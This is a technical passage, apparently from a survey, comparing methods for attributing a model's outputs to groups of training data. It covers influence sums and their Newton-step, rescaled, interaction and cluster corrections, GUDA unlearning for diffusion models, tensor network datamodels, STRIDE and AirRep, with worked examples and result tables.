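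Catalogues containing very different works can also have similar average embeddings. If two stock-photo suppliers sell pictures of animals, cars and buildings in the same proportions, their average embeddings will be nearly identical, even if one of them owns the only photographs of a white horse. Looking for the closest single image would find that supplier, but it would also credit a supplier whose white-horse photographs were redundant copies.

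Similarity also cannot show whether a group helped or harmed the model. A supplier's mislabelled deer photographs look as much like deer as correctly labelled ones, so they could receive a high similarity score while worsening the output of a classifier or of a generator that learns from captions. Gradient-based scores such as TRAK can at least be negative, which allowed Jain and colleagues to identify harmful groups.

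## Correcting the sum with curvature and interaction terms

The sum of influence scores predicts how a model changes when a group is removed, but it uses a curvature matrix that still includes the group. The most direct correction is to subtract the group's share of the curvature before inverting the matrix.

### One Newton step for the whole group

Newton's method minimises a function by fitting a quadratic to it at the current point and moving to the quadratic's minimum. Here the function is the loss on the remaining data, and the starting point is the trained parameters θ̂. Let A be the curvature matrix of the total training loss, and A_S the part of it that comes from group S. One Newton step gives

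$$\theta_{\text{Newton}}=\hat\theta+(A-A_S)^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta).$$

The summed influence estimate uses the same formula with A⁻¹ in place of (A − A_S)⁻¹. The Newton step is exact for least squares but approximate for other losses, because their curvature also changes as the parameters move.

In least squares, each removed example contributes to the parameter change in proportion to its prediction error, and the estimates differ only in how they weight these contributions. The influence sum gives every contribution a weight of 1. Removing each example alone and adding up the results gives weights of 1/(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ is the leverage. With its new inverse, the Newton step multiplies the prediction errors by (I − K)⁻¹, where the matrix K has the leverages on its diagonal and the overlaps between examples everywhere else. Suppose we remove two examples with equal prediction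 errors, leverages of 0.2 and an overlap of 0.19. The weights are then 1 for the influence sum, 1.25 for the separate removals and 1.64 for the Newton step. Without the overlap, the Newton step's weight would also be 1.25.

Each group has its own A_S and therefore needs its own inverse, while influence functions reuse one inverse for all groups. Rubinstein and Hopkins say this is why people rarely use the Newton step at scale. With gradients projected to 32,768 dimensions, a modern GPU should take a few seconds to compute an inverse. That is fast enough for ten classes, but 100,000 artists would take days. Small catalogues need less computation because K has only one row per work. A catalogue of 20 works needs only a 20 × 20 inverse, although this shortcut requires the gradient of each work.

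The Newton step also isn't additive. We can't get the effect of removing two catalogues by adding their separate effects, or find the most influential group of 100 images by ranking them individually.

### Rescaling each example

The rescaled influence function, which Rubinstein and Hopkins proposed in 2025, keeps the sum. It takes a separate Newton step for each example and adds up the steps:

$$\theta_{\text{RIF}}=\hat\theta+\sum_{i\in S}(A-A_i)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta).$$

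For logistic regression and similar models, this means dividing each influence score by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the example's leverage, so there is no need to compute a new inverse for each example. TRAK drops this denominator, while DAS keeps it.

The correction matters most when a model has many parameters relative to the amount of data. In least squares with 2,048 image features, for example, the average leverage is 0.21 for 9,600 images but 0.002 for a million. A strong penalty on large parameters also reduces leverage, and Rubinstein and Hopkins found that the rescaled and ordinary estimates agreed under such a penalty.

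They tested the method on logistic regression with five data sets of images, emails and sounds. Many of the removed groups were coherent, such as the nearest neighbours of one example or examples with similar values of one feature. The rescaled sums were usually close to the results of retraining and agreed with the Newton step, while the ordinary sums were usually too small. For photographs of cats and dogs, the ordinary sums also put the groups in the wrong order, because groups chosen in different ways needed different correction factors. The rescaled sums were less accurate on the sound recordings.

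These results suggest that overlaps between examples matter little in many coherent groups. But the largest groups contained only 5% of the training data, half the share of a CIFAR-10 class. The rescaled sum also still ignores overlaps, so it corrects almost none of the error for near-duplicates, as with the ninety identical numbers.

The rescaled sum is also too small for large random groups, because it accounts only for each example's own share of the curvature and not for the group's. In 2026, Rubinstein and Hopkins proposed multiplying it by n/(n − k), where n is the number of training examples and k is the number removed. When a tenth of the data is removed, this factor is 1.11. In tests with random groups from artificial data and film reviews, the doubly rescaled sum and the Newton step were both much more accurate than the other two estimates, especially for large groups.

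The second factor is the same for all groups of equal size, so it can't change the ranking of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It also depends on a group's share of the examples, not its share of the information. For the ten distant points that reversed the slope of a regression line, the second factor would be 1.01, but the sum of their separate effects is about 24 times too small.

### How quickly the errors grow

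Older error bounds for the Newton step required the loss to have at least some minimum upward curvature everywhere. Logistic regression doesn't satisfy this, because its curvature approaches zero as the parameters grow. Adding a penalty of strength λ provides a minimum, but the error bound then scales as 1/λ³. With typical penalties, the bound gets worse as the training set grows, even though the estimates get better.

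The new proof by Rubinstein and Hopkins uses the curvature only near the point where the Newton step ends. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so the gradient remaining after the step, divided by the lowest curvature nearby, limits how far away the minimum can be. Checking these conditions doesn't require retraining the model.

For logistic regression on random Gaussian data, the errors depend on both k and the number of parameters, d. The table gives their growth rates in k and d, omitting constants, logarithms and a common factor of 1/n².

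| Removed group | Error of the Newton step | Gap between the influence sum and the Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| Random | kd | k^1.5 d^0.5 + k^0.5 d^1.5 |
| Worst possible | k² + kd | k² + k^0.5 d^1.5 |

Suppose a model has 10 parameters and we remove 1,000 random examples from a very large data set. The Newton step's error is about 10,000 units, and the gap between the Newton step and the influence sum is about 100,000, so the influence sum is roughly ten times less accurate. For the worst group of 1,000, both figures are about a million, and the theory no longer shows any advantage for the Newton step. Coherent groups probably lie between these extremes.

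### Extending the expansion by one term

In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2020), Basu, You and Feizi tried another way of accounting for the changing curvature. The influence function uses a straight line to approximate how the best parameters move as the group's weight falls to zero. They added a second-order term so that the approximation can curve.

For a quadratic loss, we can work out how much this should help by expanding the correction factor, where s is again the group's share of the curvature in one direction:

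$$\frac{1}{1-s}=1+s+s^2+s^3+\cdots$$

The correct factor is 1/(1 − s), which expands to 1 + s + s² + …. The influence sum includes only the 1, and a second-order expansion includes 1 + s. If s is 0.1, the second-order expansion gives 1.1 and the correct factor is about 1.11. If s is 0.9, it gives 1.9 and the correct factor is 10. The extra term removes 90% of the influence sum's error in the first case but only 10% in the second, where the error is much larger.

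Heo and colleagues point out that a second-order expansion can also be unreliable for neural networks, because when the loss has many minima, the best parameters may not change smoothly as the group's weight falls. They note that Basu and colleagues themselves reported worse results for nonlinear models. In Heo and colleagues' experiments, adding the second-order term to the influence sum gave unstable results. Adding it to their own method changed almost nothing or made the estimates substantially worse.

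### Interactions in the measured quantity

In May 2026, Heo and colleagues proposed a correction for the curvature of f, the quantity being measured, instead of the curvature of the training loss. They keep the ordinary estimate of how the parameters move but expand f to second order:

$$\Delta f\approx g^{\top}v+\tfrac12\,v^{\top}H_f\,v,\qquad v=\sum_{i\in S}v_i,\qquad v_i=\tfrac1n\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta).$$

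Here Δf is the change in f, g is the gradient of f at the trained parameters, and H_f contains the second derivatives of f. The vector v is the predicted change in the parameters, and vᵢ is example i's part of it. The first term is the usual sum, and the second is the interaction term. We can split the interaction term into one contribution for each pair of examples, which is proportional to

$$\kappa(z_i,z_j)=v_i^{\top}H_f\,v_j.$$

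The pairs include each example paired with itself.

In the earlier example with a test loss of ½e², removing ten helpful examples raised the loss by 1.5, but the influence estimates added up to only 1. Pairing each of the ten examples with itself adds 0.005 per example, and the 45 pairs of different examples add 0.01 each. This total correction of 0.5 makes the estimate exact. It takes little extra computing, because it multiplies H_f by the single vector v and needs no new inverse for the group.

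For logistic regression, the contribution of a pair has a simple form:

$$\kappa(z_a,z_b)=(p_a-y_a)(p_b-y_b)\,\langle x_a,x_b\rangle_M.$$

The label y is 1 or 0, p is the predicted probability that it is 1, and the last factor measures the similarity of the two inputs, weighted by the two curvature matrices. Suppose a model tells deer from horses and gives two deer photographs probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 of showing a deer. Their prediction errors are −0.2 and −0.1, so the product of the errors is +0.02. If the second photograph instead shows a horse and the model gives it a 0.3 probability of showing a deer, its error is +0.3 and the product is −0.06.

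Two similar deer photographs are redundant because they move the model in the same direction. Once the first has lowered the test loss, the second has less left to improve, so adding both helps less than their separate effects suggest. Photographs of a deer and a similar-looking horse move the model in opposite directions, which helps it separate the two classes. When Heo and colleagues averaged κ over pairs of classes, the averages were highest for pairs of images from the same class and lowest for pairs from different classes that look alike.

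The same pattern holds for neural networks if we replace the inputs with the gradients of the network's outputs. Suppose a ten-class classifier is usually right and spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other classes. Then the prediction errors of two examples from the same class produce a factor nine times as large in magnitude as the errors of two examples from different classes, and with the opposite sign.

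However, v still uses the full curvature matrix, so this method doesn't fix the problem that the Newton step addresses. If the predicted change in the parameters is too small by a factor of 10, the interaction term is too small by a factor of 100. We could use the Newton step's parameter change in the same formula, but Heo and colleagues didn't test this combination.

### A test on similar groups

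Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with retraining on six combinations of data set and model. They used logistic regression and a small neural network on handwritten digits, small networks on pictures of clothing, concrete strength data and Parkinson's disease measurements, and ResNet-9, a deeper network, on CIFAR-10. To make the test hard, they built each group from a random training example and its 399 nearest neighbours, according to the model's predictions. Groups from the smaller concrete data set had 100 members. For each group, they retrained from scratch and measured the change in average loss on test data.

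The Spearman correlation of the plain influence sum ranged from high on handwritten digits to nearly zero on the hardest combinations. Adding the interaction term gave the highest correlation in all six cases and raised it by up to 0.67. Summed TRAK scores and summed TracIn scores did about as well as the plain influence sum.

This is some of the clearest evidence against adding up per-example scores for coherent groups. All the groups for a given model had the same size, so a method couldn't rank them well just by giving larger groups higher scores. The evaluation also compared the scores with results from actual retraining. But each group contained less than 1% of CIFAR-10, and TRAK used gradients projected to 2,048 dimensions, a tenth of the number Park and colleagues used for that data set.

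Using the average test loss as f may have made the interaction term unusually important. Training roughly minimises this loss along with the training loss, so its gradient at the trained parameters can be small. The plain sum depends entirely on that gradient, while the interaction term depends on the curvature. The loss on one generated picture isn't usually near a minimum, so its gradient may be larger and the interaction term may add less.

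### Choosing training data for Llama

Heo and colleagues also used the interaction term to choose fine-tuning data for Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven tasks, they used each method to pick the 5% of about 270,000 instruction-and-answer examples that should help most, then fine-tuned the model on those examples and tested it.

Their method picks examples one at a time. After each pick, it lowers the value of the remaining candidates that would change the model in a similar way. "Additive influence" in the table uses the same gradients but takes the examples with the highest individual scores. RDS+ and NV-Embed choose examples whose text embeddings resemble the task. GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

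| Selection method | Average over seven tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Additive influence | 57.3 | 19.4 |
| Random choice | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| RDS+ | 61.1 | 58.4 |
| NV-Embed | 61.8 | 58.0 |
| Influence with interactions | 66.9 | 52.7 |

Additive influence did worse than random choice on six of the seven tasks. The interaction term made it the best method on five, and added only about 50 seconds of computing per task to a pipeline that took 31 GPU-hours. The two similarity methods did better on GSM8K, perhaps because its problems are so alike that finding near-identical examples works well.

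A smaller experiment suggests why the additive method failed. When Heo and colleagues selected images of handwritten digits, the highest individual scores were concentrated in a few classes, so the new model was trained on too few examples of the others. With the interaction term, the selection was as varied as a random one. The Llama result shows that examples with high individual scores can form a poor group. It doesn't show that the interaction terms have the right size, because another way of encouraging variety might also help.

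### Separate corrections for parts of a group

A single correction factor can't fix a sum whose parts need different factors. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues proposed splitting the group into clusters with similar gradients and correcting each cluster's contribution separately. If Δθ₁, …, Δθ_c are the parameter changes that the influence function predicts for removing each of the c clusters, their estimate is

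$$\theta(\alpha)=\hat\theta+\alpha_1\Delta\theta_1+\cdots+\alpha_c\Delta\theta_c.$$

Setting every weight α to 1 gives the ordinary sum. Choi and colleagues instead choose the weights that minimise a quadratic approximation of the loss after the group is removed, using curvature that excludes the group. This is a Newton step restricted to the c cluster directions. Finding the weights requires solving only a c × c system of equations, rather than inverting a new full-size matrix.

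With one cluster, the weight is 1/(1 − s), where s is the group's share of the curvature along the predicted change. This weight can correct the size of the estimate but not its sign. The earlier group had a summed score of −2, from contributions of +3 and −5, but a real effect of +10. If two clusters matched the directions of these two contributions, the method would give them weights of 5 and 1 and get the right answer.

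Choi and colleagues tested this on random groups. Instead of retraining, they used the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the reference that stays near the trained model. The table gives the median R² over the test examples.

| Model and share of data removed | Plain sum | One weight | Two clusters | Full Newton-type step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish, 30% | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 | 0.990 |
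| Small network, handwritten digits, 10% | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 | not reported |

For dogs and fish, using two clusters instead of a single overall weight raised R² from 0.891 to 0.945. For ResNet-9, it raised R² from 0.965 to 0.975, but most of the improvement over the plain sum came from the single weight. The full step uses the same quadratic approximation without restricting the directions. It scores higher, so two clusters still leave out part of the available correction.

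The clusters can be very unequal in size. In the group of handwritten digits that Choi and colleagues show in detail, one cluster had 5,997 images and the other had three. Yet across all the groups of digits, dropping the smaller cluster's contribution lowered the median R² from 0.995 to 0.636. The method may therefore work partly by isolating a few unusual images with large gradients. If an artist's catalogue contains a few works like that, they may affect its total far out of proportion to their number.

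Finding the clusters can also be fast. Ordinary distances between gradients took 0.3 seconds to compute for a typical group of 600 digits, while distances that use the curvature matrix took 59 seconds. In the tests that compared the final estimates, the choice barely affected their accuracy.

The plain sum looks much better here than in Heo and colleagues' experiments, with a Spearman correlation of 0.986 even on CIFAR-10. This is partly because the groups are random, so they need similar correction factors. It is also because the sum is compared with the PBRF, which leaves out the differences caused by retraining a network from scratch.

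R² can also be high when the estimates are clearly too small. If the true effects averaged zero and every estimate were 30% too small, R² would still be 0.91. Separate weights may matter more for classes or catalogues, whose correction factors may differ more than those of random groups, but Choi and colleagues didn't test them.

### What a correction near the trained model can't capture

All these methods use gradients and curvature measured on a model that has already learned from the group. A Newton step for removing the deer images from CIFAR-10 therefore can't capture which features a new network would have learned from the other nine classes. Adding more derivatives at the same point doesn't solve this if retraining leads to a distant solution.

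*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (2024) lists other effects that influence functions miss. Many parameter settings may fit the data equally well, and the training algorithm determines which one the network reaches. Training may also have several stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning, and the final parameters don't show how the data in each stage affected the next. Unrolling methods follow the training process, so they can account for these effects, but they are hard to scale to large models. The paper's method, SOURCE, approximates unrolling with a formula similar to the influence function.

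None of the experiments with these corrections used a diffusion model. DAS would be a natural candidate for a Newton step because its matrix approximates the curvature of the squared error in the noise predictions. We could subtract the group's part of that matrix, add up the predicted changes and then square the sum. D-TRAK is harder to correct because its matrix comes from a function that training doesn't minimise, so subtracting a group's part wouldn't give the curvature of the loss on the remaining training data.

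## Methods that treat the group as the unit

The corrections to the sum all use formulas to predict how the trained model would change without a group. We can instead fine-tune the model until it behaves roughly as if it had never seen the group. GUDA (Group Unlearning-based Data Attribution), from Murata and colleagues, does this without scoring individual training images.

### Making the model forget a group

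GUDA makes one copy of the full model for each group and fine-tunes each copy to forget its group (machine unlearning). It then scores a generated picture as LOGO retraining does, by subtracting each copy's ELBO from the full model's. The copies don't depend on the picture, so GUDA can make them once and reuse them for every picture generated later.

To forget the deer photographs in CIFAR-10, a copy has to learn what noise a model trained without them would have predicted in any noisy picture. Many originals could have produced the same noisy picture, each with different noise. The prediction with the lowest expected error is the average of those possible noises, weighted by how likely each original is. If the training data contains only the kept images, the average is

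$$\bar\varepsilon_t(x_t)=\sum_{j\in\text{kept}} w_j\,\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_j}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad w_j\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_j\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\Big).$$

Here xⱼ is a kept image, ᾱₜ sets the noise level as before, and the fraction is the noise that would turn xⱼ into the noisy image xₜ. The weights have the same form as in NDA but apply to whole images instead of patches.

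GUDA adds noise to a deer photograph and trains the copy to predict this average instead of the added noise. Suppose 1 − ᾱₜ is 0.5 and the closest kept images are a horse and a dog, at squared distances of 10 and 13 from the noisy deer. The horse then gets e³, or about 20, times the weight of the dog, so the copy learns to turn the noisy deer mostly into that horse. Because the weights fall quickly with distance, GUDA uses only the ten nearest kept images.

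Training on deer alone could damage everything else the copy has learned, so GUDA adds a preservation term:

$$L=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{removed}}\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\bar\varepsilon_t(x_t)\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\varepsilon_{\text{full}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2.$$

The first average is over noisy versions of the removed images. The second is over noisy versions of the kept images, and it penalises differences between the copy's predictions and the full model's, ε_full. On CIFAR-10, λ is 0.03.

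Near-duplicates inside a group cause no special difficulty. If we unlearn all 200 photographs of a white horse together, the kept images contain no white horse, so the copy learns to turn noisy white horses into brown ones or other animals. Its ELBO for a picture of a white horse should then fall sharply. If we unlearn only one of the 200, the copy barely changes, because the photograph's nearest neighbours, the other 199, are still among the kept images.

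### Where unlearning differs from retraining

The forgetting term comes from ReTrack, a technique that starts from the same loss as retraining. Training on the kept images is equivalent to predicting the average noise at noisy pictures made from those images. ReTrack makes its noisy pictures from the removed images instead, because the full model's predictions probably need to change most there. To correct for this, it multiplies the loss at each noisy picture by how likely the picture is to come from the kept images, divided by how likely it is to come from the removed ones. This weighting makes the expected loss the same as in retraining, apart from a constant.

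GUDA leaves out the ratio. For a lightly noised deer, the ratio can be almost zero because no kept image could plausibly have produced that picture. Retraining would then provide almost no training signal for it, and the network would probably remove the noise and leave the deer. GUDA would train the network to move the deer towards a horse. Murata and colleagues probably limit this problem by applying the forgetting term only at noise levels 2,000 to 3,900 of 4,000, where more of the deer is hidden. But they compute the ELBO over the whole range, and at the lower levels the copy has changed only as a side effect of training at the higher ones.

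The preservation term also makes GUDA's copy differ from a retrained network. A network retrained without deer might draw horses' legs slightly worse, because it had fewer brown legs to learn from. GUDA trains its copy to keep the full model's predictions on horse photographs, which preserves whatever the full model learned about legs from deer. GUDA may therefore underestimate how much a class contributes to pictures of other classes. This could help explain why it identified the top class well but ranked the remaining classes less well.

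Fine-tuning is also much shorter than retraining. Murata and colleagues give no bound on the total error from these approximations. They compare GUDA with retraining using only rank-based measures, so we don't know whether its scores have the right size. A royalty based on the scores would need a separate check of their size.

### Replacing a style in a text-to-image model

For a model that takes prompts, removing a style from the training data also removes the prompts that describe it. A model retrained without Abstractionism has no training images captioned with that style's words. The average noise for such a caption is therefore undefined, so GUDA changes the prompt.

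Suppose a training image shows the sea in the Abstractionism style. GUDA keeps the subject, picks one of the other 59 styles, and replaces the prompt's style words with three that describe the new style, such as "grayscale, sketchy, soft shading" for Artist Sketch. It gives the copy the original prompt and the full model the new one, with the same noisy image for both, and trains the copy to match the full model's prediction. After 2,000 updates, a prompt for Abstractionism should produce something like a mixture of the other styles.

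A model retrained without the Abstractionism images might behave differently. Stable Diffusion had already learned words such as "energetic" before it was fine-tuned on these styles, so the retrained model would presumably rely on that earlier training instead of imitating Artist Sketch.

GUDA mildly favours replacement styles whose descriptions have similar CLIP embeddings. With the published settings, a style with a similarity of 0.9 is about 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.7. Choosing the style uniformly at random barely changed how often GUDA found the top style, but it lowered the Spearman correlation from 0.239 to 0.104. That is a large drop for such a small change, so some of it may be random variation between fine-tuning runs. Repeating the runs with new seeds would show whether it is.

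As with LOGO retraining, two owners who hold the same photographs will each appear to have little effect, and measuring their joint effect requires unlearning both owners' data from another copy of the model.

### Learning how the output depends on combinations of groups

To answer questions about many combinations of groups, we can retrain the model on some of them and predict the rest. A linear datamodel does this by giving each group a fixed contribution, so it can't represent two groups that can replace each other. We could add a term for every pair of groups, every triple and so on, but the number of terms grows quickly. With 24 groups, a formula with all single, pair and triple terms has 2,325 coefficients, and one with every possible term has about 16.8 million.

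*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, published in October 2026, keeps the high-order interactions but restricts their pattern. In one version, the predicted output is a sum of R products:

$$\hat v=\sum_{r=1}^{R}u_{r1}\,u_{r2}\cdots u_{rd}.$$

Here d is the number of groups and R is the number of products. The factor u_{r,j} has one value if group j is in the training data and another if it is absent, and the researchers choose both values to fit the results of retraining. The formula has 2dR fitted values, or 192 for 24 groups and four products.

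Substitutes fit this form well. If a model can draw a white horse when at least one of d owners supplied one, the output is

$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{d}(1-z_j),$$

where zⱼ is 1 if owner j's images are in the training data and 0 otherwise. This is a constant plus one product, however many owners there are. Written out as separate interactions, the same formula needs a term for every combination of owners. In the earlier example, the model needed group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4, which defeated any sum of group scores. Four products represent it exactly.

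The other version, called a tensor train, goes through the groups in a fixed order and keeps a short list of numbers. It updates the list with one matrix if a group is present and another if it is absent. In the white horse example, the list only has to record whether any owner so far has supplied one. This works best when groups that can replace each other are adjacent in the order, so the person fitting the model needs some idea of which groups those are.

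The main test used an artificial arithmetic task in which a model must combine several relations, such as "add 4" and "add 7". Several of the 24 training groups taught the same relation and could replace each other, but the model needed groups that taught different relations together. The researchers trained a separate small transformer from scratch for each subset of groups, then fitted each datamodel to 512 or 1,024 of the results. They tested the datamodels on new subsets and on the removal of every group that taught one required relation.

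| Datamodel | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets | Error for joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| With pairs and triples | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The linear datamodel hardly improved with twice as many results to learn from, so its error comes mainly from assuming that effects add up. The tensor train halved its error for joint removal. Adding triples made predictions for new subsets much better than the linear datamodel's but made predictions for joint removal worse. As with the LDS, a good score on random subsets can therefore occur alongside large errors for the removals that matter.

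The researchers built this task to contain strong interactions, and the gains were smaller elsewhere. When they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on facts about sport and music, R² on new subsets was 0.579 for the linear datamodel, 0.668 for a sum of five products and 0.734 for an average of several such models. On news topic classification, the tensor train estimated Shapley values slightly better than the linear datamodel with 128 subsets, but simpler nonlinear methods did better across the full range of subset counts. In a test with eight groups, the researchers retrained on all 256 combinations to get exact answers. A sum of products fitted to 64 of them gave the lowest errors for Shapley values and interactions between pairs and triples, but with 32 it was no better than simpler methods.

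The fitted formula can estimate the effect of removing any set of groups without further retraining, whereas the Shapley estimate of Lin, Lu and colleagues gives only one number per contributor. But retraining 512 models at the speed of Murata and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs would take more than a year on one GPU. Each new picture would also need its own formula, fitted to its ELBO under every retrained model.

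### Perturbing subsets without retraining

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, avoid the retraining by learning small adjustments to a language model whose parameters stay fixed. They draw overlapping subsets of the training data and learn one adjustment for each. For an input x, the adjusted outputs for subset k are

$$\tilde o_k(x)=o(x)+B(h_x)\,a_k.$$

The original outputs o(x) are the model's raw scores for each possible next token. B is a small network, shared by all the subsets, that compresses the model's internal features hₓ into 32 numbers. Each subset has its own matrix aₖ, which converts these numbers into changes in the outputs.

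STRIDE trains each adjustment to improve predictions on the examples in its subset, leave predictions on other examples unchanged, and have effects that a sum of per-example scores can explain. To attribute a new text, STRIDE measures how each adjustment changes the loss on that text. It then fits per-example scores whose sums reproduce those changes, with a penalty that sets most scores to zero.

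The penalty makes it possible to recover millions of scores from few measurements. If only s of n examples matter, the theory requires a number of subsets proportional to s log(n/s). For 50 influential examples among 11.4 million, this expression is about 617, and Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets. They retrained models only to test the results, using 256 subsets.

STRIDE works with subsets but assumes that effects add up, so its estimate for a supplier is still a sum of per-example scores. Its training also discourages interactions. Removing the training objective that makes effects additive lowered the LDS on the largest model from 0.167 to 0.092. This drop is unsurprising because the LDS itself adds up scores. STRIDE's adjustments also imitate extra training on a subset, and the calculation uses no model trained without that subset. Dagli and colleagues acknowledge that the additive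 assumption may fail when a model memorises examples.

The zeros are also a problem for groups. In the tests on pretraining, a typical text had only about 55 nonzero scores among more than a million examples. With a thousand suppliers, at least 945 would score exactly zero, including any whose influence consisted of many small contributions. We could instead build the subsets from whole suppliers and recover one score for each, though Dagli and colleagues didn't test this. The scores would include interactions within a supplier's data but not between suppliers.

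STRIDE attributed outputs to individual pretraining examples more accurately than the alternatives. On models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, its LDS was 0.158 to 0.179, compared with 0.113 to 0.127 for LoGra, which uses compressed gradients. Attributing 500 texts on the largest model took 9.9 hours, and Dagli and colleagues estimate that LoGra would have taken 52 hours. On a CIFAR-10 image classifier, however, LoGra had the highest LDS, and TracIn also scored higher than STRIDE.

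### Training an embedding to predict influence

Similarity baselines use embeddings trained for another purpose. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AirRep, which trains an embedding specifically for attribution, using the results of real fine-tuning runs on groups of examples.

To create the training signal, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, 10,000 times, each time on a different set of 1,000 examples. They measured each model's loss on a pool of test examples and compared the runs in pairs. If one set lowered the loss on a test example more than the other did, AirRep should give it a higher score for that example. They ignored pairs with almost equal results, since the order might be random, and gave more weight to pairs with clear differences.

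AirRep starts from GTE-Small, an ordinary text-embedding network with 30 million parameters. It scores a group S for a text x by a weighted average:

$$f(x,S)=\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i s_i,\qquad s_i=e(x)^\top e(z_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp|s_i|}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp|s_j|}.$$

Here e is the embedding, so sᵢ is the similarity between the text and training example zᵢ. The attention weights αᵢ are largest for the examples with the strongest positive or negative scores. If one example in a group of ten scores 3 and the others score 0, the ordinary mean is 0.3, but the example that scores 3 gets 69% of the weight, so AirRep's score is about 2.07.

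This formula misses some group effects. Duplicating every example in a group leaves its score unchanged, so a catalogue of 1,000 works may score no higher than one of 10. The training sets were all the same size, so AirRep never had to learn the effect of size. The score also depends only on how each member compares with x, not on how the members compare with each other, so ten copies of one useful text score the same as ten different texts that are equally close to x. Sun and colleagues motivate the weights with a higher-order influence formula in which an example's weight does depend on its alignment with the rest of its group, and they describe AirRep's version as a simplification.

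AirRep's score for a group also doesn't depend on the training data outside that group. AirRep learns how useful a set is when a model trains on that set alone, so the score reflects the effect of adding data, not removing it. Two owners with the same useful texts would both score highly, although removing either owner's data might have almost no effect.

The table gives the LDS for Qwen2.5-0.5B on four fine-tuning data sets. The LoGra results are for a version that stores 48 times as many numbers per example as AirRep.

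| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Small similarity | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.268 |
| LoGra | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.268 |
| AirRep | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.461 |
| STRIDE | 0.193 | 0.243 | 0.161 | 0.400 |

AirRep beat LoGra on all four, but only slightly on FLAN and Tulu. The STRIDE results come from Dagli and colleagues, who used only five subsets for SafeRLHF, so that comparison is weak.

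AirRep's trained embedding and its attention weights both contributed to its results. Training the embedding but using an ordinary mean raised the average LDS from 0.077 to 0.198, slightly above LoGra's 0.185. Adding the attention weights raised it to 0.262. Adding such weights to GTE-Small or LoGra without training helped very little. AirRep also worked for larger Qwen models, up to seven billion parameters, without further training, and roughly matched the best gradient methods on them.

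Another test, on the 12 source data sets combined in Tulu, is closer to the problem of finding a supplier. AirRep's top training example came from the same source as the test example in 88.2% of cases, compared with 86.0% for LoGra and 76.6% for GTE-Small. This shows that AirRep can match text by source, but not that the source influenced the model.

In a later experiment, Dagli and colleagues separated resemblance from influence more directly. They put copies of mathematics problems into a model's fine-tuning data and checked whether attribution methods could find them. AirRep found the copies for 89.8% of the problems the model had memorised and 94.2% of those it hadn't. AirRep finds matching text whether or not the model learned from it, because it computes its embeddings without using the model under study.

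The 10,000 fine-tuning runs only have to be done once if the embedding works on new data. Sun and colleagues also considered training a smaller version from scratch for each attribution task. The smaller version matched a compact version of LoGra and needed less total computing time when there were more than about 475,000 examples to process. They tested only the fine-tuning of language models. An image version would need its own training runs, which would take far longer if each had to produce a usable image generator.

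### Choosing a method for three cases

Suppose first that we want to attribute a CIFAR-10 diffusion model's pictures to the ten classes, which won't change. If payments depend on the result, LOGO retraining with at least two seeds is worth the computing time, because it measures the size of each effect and shows how much that size varies between seeds. If we only need the main source of each picture, GUDA gives a similar answer with far less computation. We could still retrain without two or three of the classes to check the size of GUDA's scores.

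With ten groups, we can also examine all 45 pairs. Unlearning a pair should take about as long as unlearning one class, so all 45 would take roughly five hours on one GPU. If unlearning two groups together has a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, the groups are substitutes. GUDA has not been tested on pairs, but the procedure is the same. A tensor network datamodel is worthwhile only if we need to predict the effects of many larger combinations and have enough compute to retrain dozens or hundreds of models.

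If a thousand suppliers provided the images for a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, unlearning all of them, each in its own copy of the model, would take about 19 days on one GPU at the speed of Murata and colleagues' experiment with styles. At the same speed, computing one picture's ELBO under all the copies would take nearly 18 minutes. A sum of five products would require fitting 10,000 numbers, and the main test of that method had only 24 groups.

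A two-stage search is more practical. We can store one summed gradient per supplier, use these gradients to choose perhaps 20 candidates for a disputed picture, and unlearn only those, which would take about nine hours. The gradient scores could miss suppliers whose images duplicate each other's, so we should also use image embeddings to find suppliers with near-identical material and unlearn them together. If unlearning such a group has a large effect, we still need a rule for dividing the credit among its members, such as the Shapley value.

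In the last case, the model's owner doesn't yet know which groups people will ask about. Per-example gradients are useful because we can add them up for any group later. For a language model, AirRep's embeddings would take much less space, at about 1.5 KB per example, but they would be better at showing resemblance than influence.

Once somebody names a group, such as the works of one photographer, we can use the stored information to make a first estimate of its influence, then check that estimate by unlearning the group. The photographer's images may also belong to several styles, but this doesn't matter for a single removal, which needs only a list of images to forget and a list to keep. The owner has to keep the training images themselves, because GUDA uses both the removed and the kept images when it fine-tunes the copy.
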